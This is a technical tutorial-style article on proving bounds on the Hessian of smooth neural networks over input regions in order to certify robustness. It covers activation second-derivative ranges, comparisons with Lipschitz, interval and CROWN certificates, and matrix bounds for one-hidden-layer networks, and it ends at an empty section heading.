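# Bounding the Hessian of a neural network over an input region

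## Gradients, Hessians and certificates over a region

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into numerical scores. The gradient of a score gives the direction in which the score increases fastest and how steep that increase is. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. Bounding the Hessian over a region means proving limits on those second derivatives that hold for every input in the region. Researchers want such limits mostly for certification, which means proving that no small change to an input can alter the class a classifier assigns to it. They also use them to find a set that contains every output a network can produce, for instance when the network steers a drone.

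In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) gave what they believed were the first provable Hessian bounds for deep networks. Most earlier certificates used only slopes, and slope-based methods are still the baseline that Hessian bounds must improve on.

### The network and its margin

A feed-forward network passes an input x through k layers. Layer l multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to each entry:

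z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,  a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(z⁽ˡ⁾),  starting from a⁽⁰⁾ = x.

Each entry of z⁽ˡ⁾ is a pre-activation, the number entering one neuron. The last layer has no activation, so z⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the class scores, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The notation also covers convolutional networks, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication. After training, the weights and biases are fixed and only x varies. The activation σ must be smooth, meaning that it has a continuous second derivative σ''. The sigmoid, tanh and softplus (log(1 + eᶻ)) are all smooth in this sense.

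For an input of correct class y and a rival class t, the margin is f(x) = z_y⁽ᵏ⁾ − z_t⁽ᵏ⁾. It is positive when y scores higher than t and zero on the decision boundary between them. Replacing the last weight matrix with its row y minus its row t gives a network whose single output is f, so any bound for a network with one output applies to the margin. A full certificate has to cover every rival class. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, define the margin with the opposite sign, so their inequalities are reversed.

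### Slope, curvature and the ordering of matrices

The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of first derivatives of f, one per input coordinate. It points in the direction in which f increases fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. The Hessian H(x) is the symmetric matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th first derivative changes with the j-th coordinate. For a unit vector u, uᵀH(x)u is the second derivative of f at x along the direction u. If it is positive, f curves upward along that direction at x, and if it is negative, f curves downward.

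Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions along which it only stretches, shrinks or flips vectors, and its eigenvalues are the factors by which it does so. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian are the function's largest and smallest second derivatives along unit directions. The spectral norm ‖A‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. For a symmetric matrix, this equals the largest absolute eigenvalue.

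The ordering A ⪯ B means that B − A has no negative eigenvalue, or equivalently that uᵀAu ≤ uᵀBu for every vector u. Many pairs of matrices have no order, because each exceeds the other in some direction. Matrix bounds for a region are symmetric matrices N and M such that N ⪯ H(x) ⪯ M for every x in the region. A curvature bound is coarser, a single number K such that ‖H(x)‖ ≤ K throughout the region.

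A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that on a convex region, the smallest valid L equals the largest gradient length. K is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient rather than of the function itself.

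### From one point to a region

Software can compute the Hessian at any one input exactly, but that value puts no limit on the Hessian a step away. Take a network with one input and one softplus neuron, and the margin

f(x) = 0.5 − ⅛ log(1 + e^(8(x−1))).

At x = 0 the margin is 0.5, the slope is about −0.0003 and the second derivative is about −0.003. A parabola with those values reaches zero about 19 units to the right. The real boundary is at x = 1.5, because the second derivative drops to −2 near x = 1 and the function turns downward. Sampling the Hessian at more inputs makes such an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. Singla and Feizi sample it over test images, but only to get a lower estimate of the true curvature, which they use to judge how loose their proven upper bound is.

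Taylor's theorem shows what a proof needs instead. For a starting input x₀ and a step δ,

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(ξ)δ,  where ξ = x₀ + θδ for some θ between 0 and 1.

This is an equation, with no approximation in it. The difficulty is that ξ can be anywhere on the segment from x₀ to x₀ + δ, and it moves when δ changes. A Hessian bound is therefore safe to insert only if it holds at every point of that segment. Balls and boxes are convex, so a bound that is valid throughout such a region covers every segment inside it. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, insert N and M in this way:

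f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀNδ ≤ f(x₀ + δ) ≤ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀMδ.

N gives a lower bound on the function and M gives an upper bound. A certificate for a correct classification needs the lower bound, since the class cannot change to t while that bound is above zero. The upper bound limits the largest output over a region, and it can also prove that a misclassified input exists nearby. If only a curvature bound K is available, the quadratic term becomes −½K‖δ‖² in the lower bound and +½K‖δ‖² in the upper bound.

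In the softplus example, N = −2 and M = 0 hold for all x. The floor is then almost exactly 0.5 − x², which stays positive out to 0.71. This is sound but less than half of the true distance, because the floor is computed as if f bent at its sharpest everywhere. A local bound gives a larger distance. For |x| ≤ 0.8, the neuron's pre-activation stays between −14.4 and −1.6, and over that interval the second derivative of f never drops below about −1.12. The new floor is positive for all |x| ≤ 0.8, but a local bound proves nothing outside the region for which it was computed.

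### Certificates from slopes

The Lipschitz certificate is the oldest method to compare against and takes the least computation. Moving the input by a distance r lowers the margin by at most Lr, so the class cannot change within a distance f(x₀)/L of x₀. In the example, L = 1, which certifies a distance of 0.5, compared with 0.71 from curvature. Curvature certifies more there because it takes into account that the function is nearly flat at x = 0, which L does not reflect. If the slope at x₀ had already been close to −1, knowing it would not have increased the certified distance. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores rather than for one margin, the certified Euclidean distance is smaller by a factor of √2 (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

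The quality of the certificate depends on how L was computed. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weights, and multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid L for the network, though usually one much larger than necessary. Overestimates multiply across layers. Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid has constant ¼, where earlier work had used 1, and over ten sigmoid layers using 1 makes the product about a million times larger. One remedy is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so that a certificate takes a single pass through the network. Another is to use a local L, which is never larger than the global one, although *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) notes that certification with it is significantly slower.

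Interval propagation tracks a range for each neuron instead of a constant. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, start from a box of inputs and store each range as a midpoint μ and a radius r. A linear layer maps these to Wμ + b and |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation is applied to the two ends of each range. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two passes through the network. The bounds can be loose because the method treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose two neurons both output tanh(x) for x between −1 and 1, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1.52 to 1.52. Gowal and colleagues found that training can adapt a network so that the bounds become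 tight. On a network trained in the ordinary way, they can be very weak.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that tracks such dependence. CROWN encloses each activation between two straight lines over that neuron's pre-activation interval. Working back from the output, it replaces each activation with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the activation's coefficient, until the bound depends only on the input. This gives one linear function above the network and one below it. The maximum and minimum of a linear function over a ball have a closed formula, which gives the output bounds. In the tanh example, the two lines are about 0.82x + 0.055 and 0.82x − 0.055. The slopes cancel in the subtraction, so the bound tightens from ±1.52 to ±0.11.

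CROWN is also the basis of α,β-CROWN, a leading current tool. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes the tool as combining linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into pieces and bounds each one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that it had the contest's top score on a vision-transformer benchmark, solving 62.5% of the instances.

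CROWN does not preserve the exact slope at the centre of the region. At x = 0, its upper line for tanh has value 0.055 and slope 0.82, while tanh has value 0 and slope 1. Sharifi and Fazlyab point out that this mismatch generally vanishes only as the region shrinks to a point, whereas a Taylor bound matches the function's value and gradient at x₀. The Taylor bound is not tighter everywhere, though, because its quadratic term grows with the square of the distance from x₀. The two approaches can also be combined, since interval propagation and CROWN both supply the pre-activation intervals used to compute local bounds on σ''.

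### Conflicting names for the order of a certificate

Singla and Feizi name a method's order after the derivative it bounds, so they call slope-based methods first-order and their own second-order. Sharifi and Fazlyab, like Entesari and colleagues, use the highest derivative evaluated at x₀. They call a bound that uses f(x₀) and L zeroth-order, and one that uses f(x₀), the gradient at x₀ and a Hessian bound first-order.

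*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) extends this second count by one step. Its second-order bound uses the exact Hessian at x₀ and a limit on how fast the Hessian can change, so the error grows with the cube of the distance from x₀. "Second-order" can therefore mean two different guarantees, depending on the paper. Two names avoid this ambiguity: a Lipschitz certificate is a guarantee from the value and L, and a curvature certificate is a guarantee from the value, the gradient and a Hessian bound.

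### Why ReLU networks are excluded

The most common activation, ReLU, is max(0, z), which has slope 0 for negative z, slope 1 for positive z and a kink at zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, and its Hessian with respect to the input is zero wherever it exists. The Hessian does not exist at kinks where the gradient jumps. Replacing the softplus in the earlier example with ReLU gives f(x) = 0.5 − max(0, x − 1), whose margin falls from 0.5 at x₀ = 0 to zero at x = 1.5. Setting N = 0 in the Taylor bound at x₀ would incorrectly give a margin of 0.5 everywhere, because the theorem does not apply when the segment crosses a kink. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) makes a similar point with a sum of two step functions, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere even though the function is not convex.

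Smoothing the kink in ReLU makes the curvature finite, but its peak grows without limit as the smooth curve approaches ReLU. If we replace the 8 in the softplus example with a general sharpness β, and ⅛ with 1/β, the peak curvature is β/4. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same divergence for its own softplus bound, and turns to a generalised Hessian that makes sense only under an integral. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) replaces ReLU with softplus while keeping the trained weights, to measure curvature for explanations. This replacement is not enough by itself for certification, because a bound on the softplus network does not automatically apply to the original ReLU network.

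Lipschitz certificates, interval propagation and CROWN need only slopes and work on ReLU networks directly. Singla and Feizi get a curved lower bound for ReLU networks without using a Hessian, but only for networks with one hidden layer. They construct a quadratic function that provably lies below the margin. In their tests, this method clearly outperformed CROWN's adaptive variant.

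## Bounding the second derivative of an activation function

Linear layers have no curvature, so a network's Hessian comes entirely from its activation functions. For a single neuron with weights w and bias b, the Hessian of σ(w·x + b) with respect to x is σ''(w·x + b) wwᵀ. Only σ'' changes with the input, because the weights are fixed. Bounding the Hessian therefore starts with finding h_L and h_U for each neuron such that h_L ≤ σ''(z) ≤ h_U for every pre-activation z the neuron can receive. These bounds can be global, holding for all real z, or local, holding on a pre-activation interval. Deep networks also need bounds on the slope σ', because the chain rule multiplies each layer's σ'' by the slopes of other layers.

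### Tanh, sigmoid and softplus

Singla and Feizi derive the standard global ranges by rewriting σ'' as a polynomial in a bounded variable. For tanh, let t = tanh z, which lies between −1 and 1. The slope is 1 − t², which lies between 0 and 1, and

σ''(z) = −2t(1 − t²).

The derivative of this polynomial with respect to t is 6t² − 2, which is zero at t = ±1/√3. Substituting these values gives σ'' = ∓4/(3√3), about ∓0.770. At t = ±1 the polynomial is zero, so the two values are the global extremes. In terms of z, tanh curves downward most sharply at z ≈ 0.658 and upward most sharply at z ≈ −0.658. (The appendix misprints the range of t as 0 to 1, which would make the upper limit 0. The final result is correct.)

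For the sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the slope is s(1 − s), which is at most ¼, and the second derivative is s'' = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). The same steps show that s'' has its extremes at s = (3 ± √3)/6, where it equals ±√3/18, about ±0.096. The tanh bound gives the same result. Since s(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), s''(z) is one eighth of the second derivative of tanh at z/2. Dividing 0.770 by 8 gives 0.096, and the extremes are at z ≈ ±1.317, twice as far from zero as those of tanh.

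The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid s, so the second derivative is s(1 − s) = ¼ − (½ − s)². This peaks at ¼ when z = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides without reaching it. Therefore, 0 is a lower bound over any input region.

### GELU and SiLU

Two newer activations, GELU and SiLU, multiply the input by a smooth step from 0 to 1. GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and SiLU, also called Swish, is z·s(z). Both dip below zero for negative inputs. SiLU has its minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, according to *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and its slope is negative to the left of that point. It therefore violates the assumption, made by Sharifi and Fazlyab and by Entesari and colleagues, that the activation never decreases.

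For GELU, with φ as the normal density,

σ' = Φ(z) + zφ(z),  σ'' = (2 − z²)φ(z),  σ''' = z(z² − 4)φ(z).

The slope reaches its extremes where σ'' = 0, at z = ±√2. Luo and colleagues prove that its maximum is 1.1289, so its minimum is −0.1289 by the symmetry σ'(−z) = 1 − σ'(z). The second derivative reaches its extremes where σ''' = 0, with a maximum of √(2/π), about 0.798, at z = 0 and a minimum of about −0.108 at z = ±2. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) derive the same ranges in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*. Their Hessian is over parameters, but the ranges depend only on the activation.

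*Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017) contains a formula for the second derivative of SiLU, which simplifies to σ''(z) = s(1 − s)(2 + z(1 − 2s)), where s is the sigmoid of z. Its maximum is 0.5, at z = 0. Setting the derivative of σ'' to zero gives z(3t² − 1) = 6t, where t = tanh(z/2). The solutions other than z = 0 have no closed form, but solving numerically gives two minima at z ≈ ±3.44, where σ'' is about −0.0369.

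| Activation | Range of σ' | Range of σ'' | Where σ'' is extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 to 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 | minimum at z ≈ 0.658, maximum at z ≈ −0.658 |
| sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | −0.0963 to 0.0963 | minimum at z ≈ 1.317, maximum at z ≈ −1.317 |
| softplus | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | maximum at z = 0, no minimum (tends to 0) |
| GELU | −0.129 to 1.129 | −0.108 to 0.798 | maximum at z = 0, minima at z = ±2 |
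| SiLU | −0.100 to 1.100 | −0.037 to 0.5 | maximum at z = 0, minima at z ≈ ±3.44 |

### Rounding and wrong constants

The limits in the table are rounded outward, because a limit even slightly inside the true range is not a valid bound. Singla and Feizi also round outward, using 0.76981 for tanh, where the true value is 0.769800 to six decimals. Omae and colleagues print the range of GELU's second derivative as −0.107… to 0.797…, and copying those digits without the dots gives an interval that is too small.

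Some published constants are wrong by more than that. *CertViT* (2023), a method for certifying vision transformers, uses 1.12, read off a plot, as GELU's largest slope. *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023) evaluates the slope at the right point, √2, but gives 1.084. Using 1.12 instead of 1.1289 is an error of only 0.8% in one layer, but it makes the product of slopes over twelve layers about 9% too small. A certificate computed from that product may still be true, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

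*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) incorrectly lists 0.362 as the largest |σ''| of Mish, the function z·tanh(log(1 + eᶻ)). Any activation of the form z·g(z) has σ''(0) = 2g'(0). For Mish, g'(0) = 0.32, so σ'' is already 0.64 at zero. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranks Mish between GELU and SiLU by curvature, which is consistent with 0.64 but not with 0.362.

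Evaluating σ'' on a grid can prove a bound on it if we also have a bound on |σ'''|, while a single evaluation is enough to refute a false one. We can make the SiLU minimum rigorous this way. For SiLU, |σ'''| stays below 1 (*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds a peak of about 0.308 numerically). If we evaluate σ'' at points 0.0001 apart, σ'' between those points is at most 0.00005 below its value at the nearest one, which is enough to prove a lower bound of −0.037. The grid only has to cover |z| ≤ 10, because σ'' stays within 0.0005 of zero beyond that.

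### Limits on a pre-activation interval

Within a region, a neuron's pre-activation usually covers a short interval [l, u], and σ'' often varies much less there than globally. Because σ'' only rises or only falls between neighbouring extreme points, its minimum and maximum over [l, u] are the smallest and largest of its values at l, at u and at any extreme points from the table that lie between them. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses the same procedure for the first derivative of GELU, where the interior points to check are ±√2.

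In the first layer, the interval has an exact formula. If the input moves from x₀ by a step δ of Euclidean length at most ε, the pre-activation changes by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| ≤ ε‖w‖. The interval is therefore

w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖ ≤ z ≤ w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖.

The steps δ = ±εw/‖w‖ reach the two ends of the interval, so no shorter interval is valid. For a box in which each coordinate moves by at most ε, the sum of the absolute values of the weights replaces ‖w‖. Later layers require interval propagation or CROWN, both of which can give an interval wider than the true one. The limits on σ'' are then looser but still valid.

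Take a tanh neuron with weights (1, 1), a pre-activation of 0.5 at x₀, and ε = 0.2. Since ‖w‖ = √2, the pre-activation stays within [0.217, 0.783]. At the ends, σ'' is about −0.408 and −0.748. The extreme point 0.658 lies inside the interval, and there σ'' is −0.770. The local range is thus about [−0.770, −0.408], compared with ±0.770 globally. (At z = 0.217 the value is −0.4078, so a proof would round the upper limit to −0.407.)

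The neuron is now known to curve downward at every input in the ball. A method can use this if it keeps h_L and h_U separate, but keeping only the largest absolute value gains nothing in this example, since that value is 0.770 both locally and globally.

Evaluating σ'' only at the endpoints of an interval can give a badly wrong bound. For GELU on [1.5, 3], σ'' is about −0.032 at z = 1.5 and −0.031 at z = 3, but it drops to −0.108 at z = 2.

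σ''' controls how fast the gap between h_L and h_U closes as the region shrinks. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives 0.779 as the largest |σ'''| for GELU, so σ'' varies by at most 0.078 over an interval of length 0.1, compared with 0.906 over the whole real line.

### Sharpening an activation

Many activations have a sharpness parameter β > 0, which replaces σ(z) with σ(βz)/β. By the chain rule, the slope becomes σ'(βz) and the second derivative becomes βσ''(βz). The range of slopes therefore stays the same, the range of the second derivative is multiplied by β, and the inputs where the extremes occur are divided by β. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) proves for Swish that the range of slopes does not depend on β.

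SiLU has a peak curvature of β/2, twice the β/4 of softplus. Yu and colleagues connect the two by a recursion that multiplies an activation's derivative g by z to get the next activation, σ(z) = z g(z). Applied to softplus, this gives SiLU. Since σ''(0) = 2g'(0), each step doubles the curvature at zero, so one more step gives an activation with a peak of β. The number of extreme points of the second derivative also grows, from one for softplus to three for SiLU and five for the next function, and the local procedure has to check all of them.

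Softplus with sharpness β lies above ReLU everywhere, and the gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals (log 2)/β. Halving this gap doubles the maximum second derivative. Bringing softplus to within 0.01 of ReLU requires β ≈ 69, which makes the maximum second derivative about 17.

This growth affects only a narrow band around zero, though. On an interval that stays at least a distance d from zero, the second derivative is below βe^(−βd), which tends to 0 as β grows. For d = 0.5, this bound is about 0.07 at β = 10 and less than 10⁻⁹ at β = 50. A sharp softplus network can therefore have tiny local bounds at most of its neurons and large ones at the few whose intervals contain zero.

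*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) notes that making β small has a drawback, because the value of softplus at zero, log 2/β, grows without bound as β shrinks. Stacking increases the value further, since n softplus functions applied in a row to zero give log(n + 1)/β. The paper instead uses a centred softplus, which adds a normalising term. Shifting an activation by a constant changes neither σ' nor σ'', so the limits above still apply.

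### ELU and a missing second derivative

ELU is z for z ≥ 0 and α(eᶻ − 1) for z < 0. With α = 1, its slope is eᶻ for z < 0 and 1 for z ≥ 0, so the slope is continuous at zero. The second derivative rises towards 1 as z approaches zero from the left but is 0 for z > 0, so it does not exist at zero.

A Taylor bound can do without σ'' at that point. What it needs is a limit on how fast σ' changes between any two points a and b:

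h_L ≤ (σ'(a) − σ'(b)) / (a − b) ≤ h_U.

For a smooth activation, these are the same limits as before. For ELU with α = 1, they are 0 and 1. To see why they are enough, write the error of the tangent line at z₀ as an integral:

σ(z) − σ(z₀) − σ'(z₀)(z − z₀) = ∫ (σ'(v) − σ'(z₀)) dv, with v running from z₀ to z.

For z > z₀, the integrand lies between h_L(v − z₀) and h_U(v − z₀), so the error lies between ½h_L(z − z₀)² and ½h_U(z − z₀)². The same limits on the error hold for z < z₀. For ELU at z₀ = 0, σ(z) therefore lies between z and z + ½z². At z = −1, these bounds are −1 and −0.5, and the true value is −0.632.

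The local procedure also works with a small change. If the pre-activation interval [l, u] lies below zero, the lower and upper bounds on the second derivative are eˡ and eᵘ. If the interval lies above zero, both bounds are 0. If it contains zero, bounds of 0 and 1 are always valid.

Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of whole networks using only the Lipschitz constant of σ', and name ELU as a case that Hessian-based analysis cannot handle. They write ELU with a general α, but their statement is true only for α = 1. For any other value, the slope jumps from α to 1 at zero, as *Continuously Differentiable Exponential Linear Units* (2017) notes. Two points on either side of zero can be arbitrarily close while their slopes differ by about |1 − α|, so no finite h_L and h_U exist. ReLU, which is ELU with α = 0, fails for the same reason.

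The 2017 paper fixes this with CELU, which replaces the left-hand piece with α(e^(z/α) − 1). Its slope is continuous for every α > 0 and changes at a rate between 0 and 1/α. CELU is the same function as ELU with ELU's own α set to 1 and its sharpness β set to 1 over CELU's α, so it too approaches ReLU only as the bound 1/α goes to infinity.

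## Matrix bounds for a network with one hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, limits on σ'' lead to matrix bounds almost immediately. The margin of such a network is

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ σ(zⱼ),  with zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ.

Here wⱼ holds the input weights of hidden neuron j, and bⱼ is its bias. The output weight vⱼ is neuron j's weight to the score of class y minus its weight to the score of class t, and c is the difference between the two output biases. Singla and Feizi, like Sharifi and Fazlyab, call this network a two-layer network because they count the output layer.

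### The Hessian as a sum over neurons

Differentiating the margin once gives ∇f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ'(zⱼ) wⱼ. Differentiating again turns σ' into σ'' and brings out a second factor of wⱼ:

H(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ''(zⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

The outer product wwᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th weight times the b-th. For any vector u, uᵀwwᵀu = (w·u)², which is never negative, so

uᵀH(x)u = Σⱼ vⱼ σ''(zⱼ) (wⱼ·u)².

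Neuron j therefore adds curvature to f only in directions that change its pre-activation zⱼ. This curvature has the same sign as vⱼσ''(zⱼ).

Since only the factors σ''(zⱼ) depend on x, a bound on the Hessian needs nothing beyond a range for each of them.

### Which limit goes into which bound

Suppose that h_L ≤ σ''(zⱼ) ≤ h_U for every input in the region, where the limits may differ between neurons. We need upper and lower bounds on the coefficient vⱼσ''(zⱼ). If vⱼ is positive, then vⱼh_L ≤ vⱼσ''(zⱼ) ≤ vⱼh_U. If vⱼ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequalities, so vⱼh_U ≤ vⱼσ''(zⱼ) ≤ vⱼh_L.

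| Output weight | Coefficient mⱼ in M | Coefficient nⱼ in N |
|---|---|---|
| vⱼ ≥ 0 | vⱼh_U | vⱼh_L |
| vⱼ < 0 | vⱼh_L | vⱼh_U |

The bounds are then M = Σⱼ mⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ and N = Σⱼ nⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. To see that M is valid, subtract the Hessian and apply the result to any vector u:

uᵀ(M − H(x))u = Σⱼ (mⱼ − vⱼσ''(zⱼ)) (wⱼ·u)².

The brackets are nonnegative by construction and the squares are always nonnegative, so the sum is never negative, which is the definition of H(x) ⪯ M. The same argument applied to H(x) − N gives N ⪯ H(x).

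This is Theorem 3 of Singla and Feizi, who write P for M and use one global pair of limits for all neurons. In their proof, they claim that a weighted sum of outer products has no negative eigenvalue if and only if every weight is non-negative. The "only if" is false, since 2wwᵀ − wwᵀ has a negative weight but no negative eigenvalue, but the theorem needs only the "if".

Sharifi and Fazlyab give each neuron its own local limits and write the sign rule as a single formula, mⱼ = h_U max(0, vⱼ) + h_L min(0, vⱼ), in which one of the two terms is always zero. Entesari and Fazlyab credit Sharifi and Fazlyab with the local versions of the bound, although Singla and Feizi had already noted that their own theorem extends to a local region and had tested the extension.

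With global limits, M and N depend only on the weights and the two classes, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for every input. Swapping the two classes changes the sign of every vⱼ, which turns M into −N. A classifier with ten classes therefore needs 45 computations rather than 90.

The global limits of tanh and the sigmoid are symmetric about zero, so N = −M. For softplus, h_L = 0 and h_U = ¼, so only neurons with positive output weights contribute to M and only those with negative output weights contribute to N. If no output weight is negative, N = 0, so the margin is convex.

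### A network with two tanh neurons

Take the margin

f(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3.

The input weights are w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1), and the output weights are 1 and −1. The two weight vectors are perpendicular, so they are the eigenvectors of H, M and N. Each has squared length 2, so each eigenvalue is twice the coefficient of the corresponding neuron.

Globally, the second derivative of tanh lies between about −0.770 and 0.770. For M, we multiply the first neuron's output weight by the upper limit, which gives 0.770. The second neuron's output weight is −1, so we multiply it by the lower limit, which also gives 0.770. Because w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ = 2I, M ≈ 1.54 I. Swapping the limits gives N ≈ −1.54 I. These global bounds allow f to curve upward or downward in every direction.

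Now restrict the input to a ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0). Both neurons then have the same pre-activation interval as the single tanh neuron in the previous section, [0.217, 0.783], on which σ'' lies between about −0.770 and −0.408. The sign rule gives

M ≈ −0.408 w₁w₁ᵀ + 0.770 w₂w₂ᵀ,  N ≈ −0.770 w₁w₁ᵀ + 0.408 w₂w₂ᵀ.

M has eigenvalues of about −0.816 and 1.540, and N has eigenvalues of about −1.540 and 0.816. The table lists the resulting ranges, rounded outward, for the second derivative of f along the two diagonals. It also covers a ball of half the radius, on which σ'' lies between −0.770 and −0.606.

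| Inputs covered | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| all inputs | −1.54 to 1.54 | −1.54 to 1.54 |
| ball of radius 0.2 | −1.54 to −0.81 | 0.81 to 1.54 |
| ball of radius 0.1 | −1.54 to −1.21 | 1.21 to 1.54 |
| the point (0.5, 0), exactly | −1.454 | 1.454 |

As with the single neuron, the largest absolute value is the same locally as globally, so the curvature bound K stays at 1.54. But we can now prove from the local matrices that f curves downward along (1, 1) and upward along (1, −1) at every input in the ball.

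The example also shows why the sign rule matters. If we used h_U in M for both neurons, the global M would have an eigenvalue of −1.54 along (1, −1). But the true second derivative in that direction is 1.454 at (0.5, 0), so M would not be an upper bound.

### Keeping the whole matrix

For a step of length 0.2 along (1, −1), the quadratic term in the lower Taylor bound is at least +0.016 if we use the local N. It is −0.031 if we keep only K.

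Sharifi and Fazlyab use the full matrix when a network has one hidden layer. To limit the largest value of f on a ball, they maximise

f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀMδ  over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If M has a positive eigenvalue, this function is not concave, and an ordinary search may stop at a local maximum. The problem has only one constraint, however, and its dual has the same optimal value. The dual minimises

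λε² + ¼ ∇f(x₀)ᵀ(λI − ½M)⁻¹∇f(x₀)

over a single number λ ≥ 0, which must be large enough that λI − ½M has no negative eigenvalue. (Where the inverse does not exist, a pseudo-inverse replaces it and the gradient must satisfy an extra condition.) Bisection on λ finds the minimum.

For the tanh example on the ball of radius 0.2, f(x₀) = 0.3 and the gradient is about (0, 1.573). The best λ is about 4.24, and the upper bound on f is 0.625. Keeping only K gives a bound of 0.645. The true maximum is about 0.618, so using the full matrix instead of only K removes nearly three quarters of the overestimate.

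This exact solution depends on the region being a ball. A box has one constraint for each coordinate, and the dual problem can then have a different optimal value from the original. Sharifi and Fazlyab instead enclose the box in a ball, which gives a valid bound, but the ball can be much larger than the box. For an image with 784 pixels, each allowed to change by at most ε, the ball has a radius of 28ε.

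The certificate of Singla and Feizi uses only the largest eigenvalue of M and the smallest eigenvalue of N. Local limits would not improve it in the tanh example, because those eigenvalues remain ±1.54. With many neurons, the two eigenvalues usually shrink in magnitude, because some neurons probably cannot reach their global worst case inside a small ball.

Singla and Feizi measured the effect of local limits on sigmoid networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, trained on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. For a network trained in the ordinary way, local limits raised the mean certified radius from 0.501 to 0.585. The share of test images classified correctly and certified to a radius of 0.5 rose from 54.17% to 58.06%. The gain was much smaller for networks trained with a penalty on curvature. Their mean radius rose from 1.571 to 1.605 at one penalty strength and from 1.672 to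 1.683 at a stronger one.

The procedure behind these figures runs for five rounds, and each round computes new bounds on a ball whose radius is the one certified in the previous round. Bounds computed on one ball cannot certify a larger ball, so a strict version would instead report the smaller of the last two radii. The difference is small if the rounds have nearly converged.

### Where the bounds are loose

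The difference between the two bounds has a simple form:

M − N = Σⱼ |vⱼ| (h_U − h_L) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

Part of this gap is unavoidable because the Hessian varies over the region. As the region shrinks, each h_U − h_L shrinks at least in proportion to the region's radius, and both matrices approach the exact Hessian at the centre. In the tanh example, M − N falls from 3.08 I globally to 0.72 I on the ball of radius 0.2 and 0.33 I on the ball of radius 0.1.

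The rest of the gap is slack that arises because M uses each neuron's worst value separately, even though a single input may not produce all of those values at once. In the tanh example, this adds no slack globally. At x = (0, −0.658), the pre-activations are −0.658 and 0.658, both neurons are at their worst values, and the Hessian equals M.

No input in the ball of radius 0.2 reaches M. The first pre-activation would have to fall to 0.217 while the second rose to 0.658, and the only input that does both is about 0.229 from the centre. Along the x₁ axis, M gives an upper bound of 0.362 on the second derivative, but the largest second derivative in the ball is about 0.335.

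That is a mild case, because two perpendicular neurons with two inputs can vary independently over the whole plane. A network with 1,024 neurons and 784 inputs cannot set all its pre-activations freely. The slack can be severe when neurons have similar input weights and output weights of opposite sign. Consider

f(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x + 0.1).

The two terms nearly cancel, and the true second derivative never exceeds 0.2 in absolute value. The global construction gives M = 1.54 because it allows the first neuron's pre-activation to be −0.658 while the second's is +0.658, although the two always differ by exactly 0.1. For |x| ≤ 0.1, local limits lower M to 0.58, still almost three times the true maximum.

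### Finding the extreme eigenvalues

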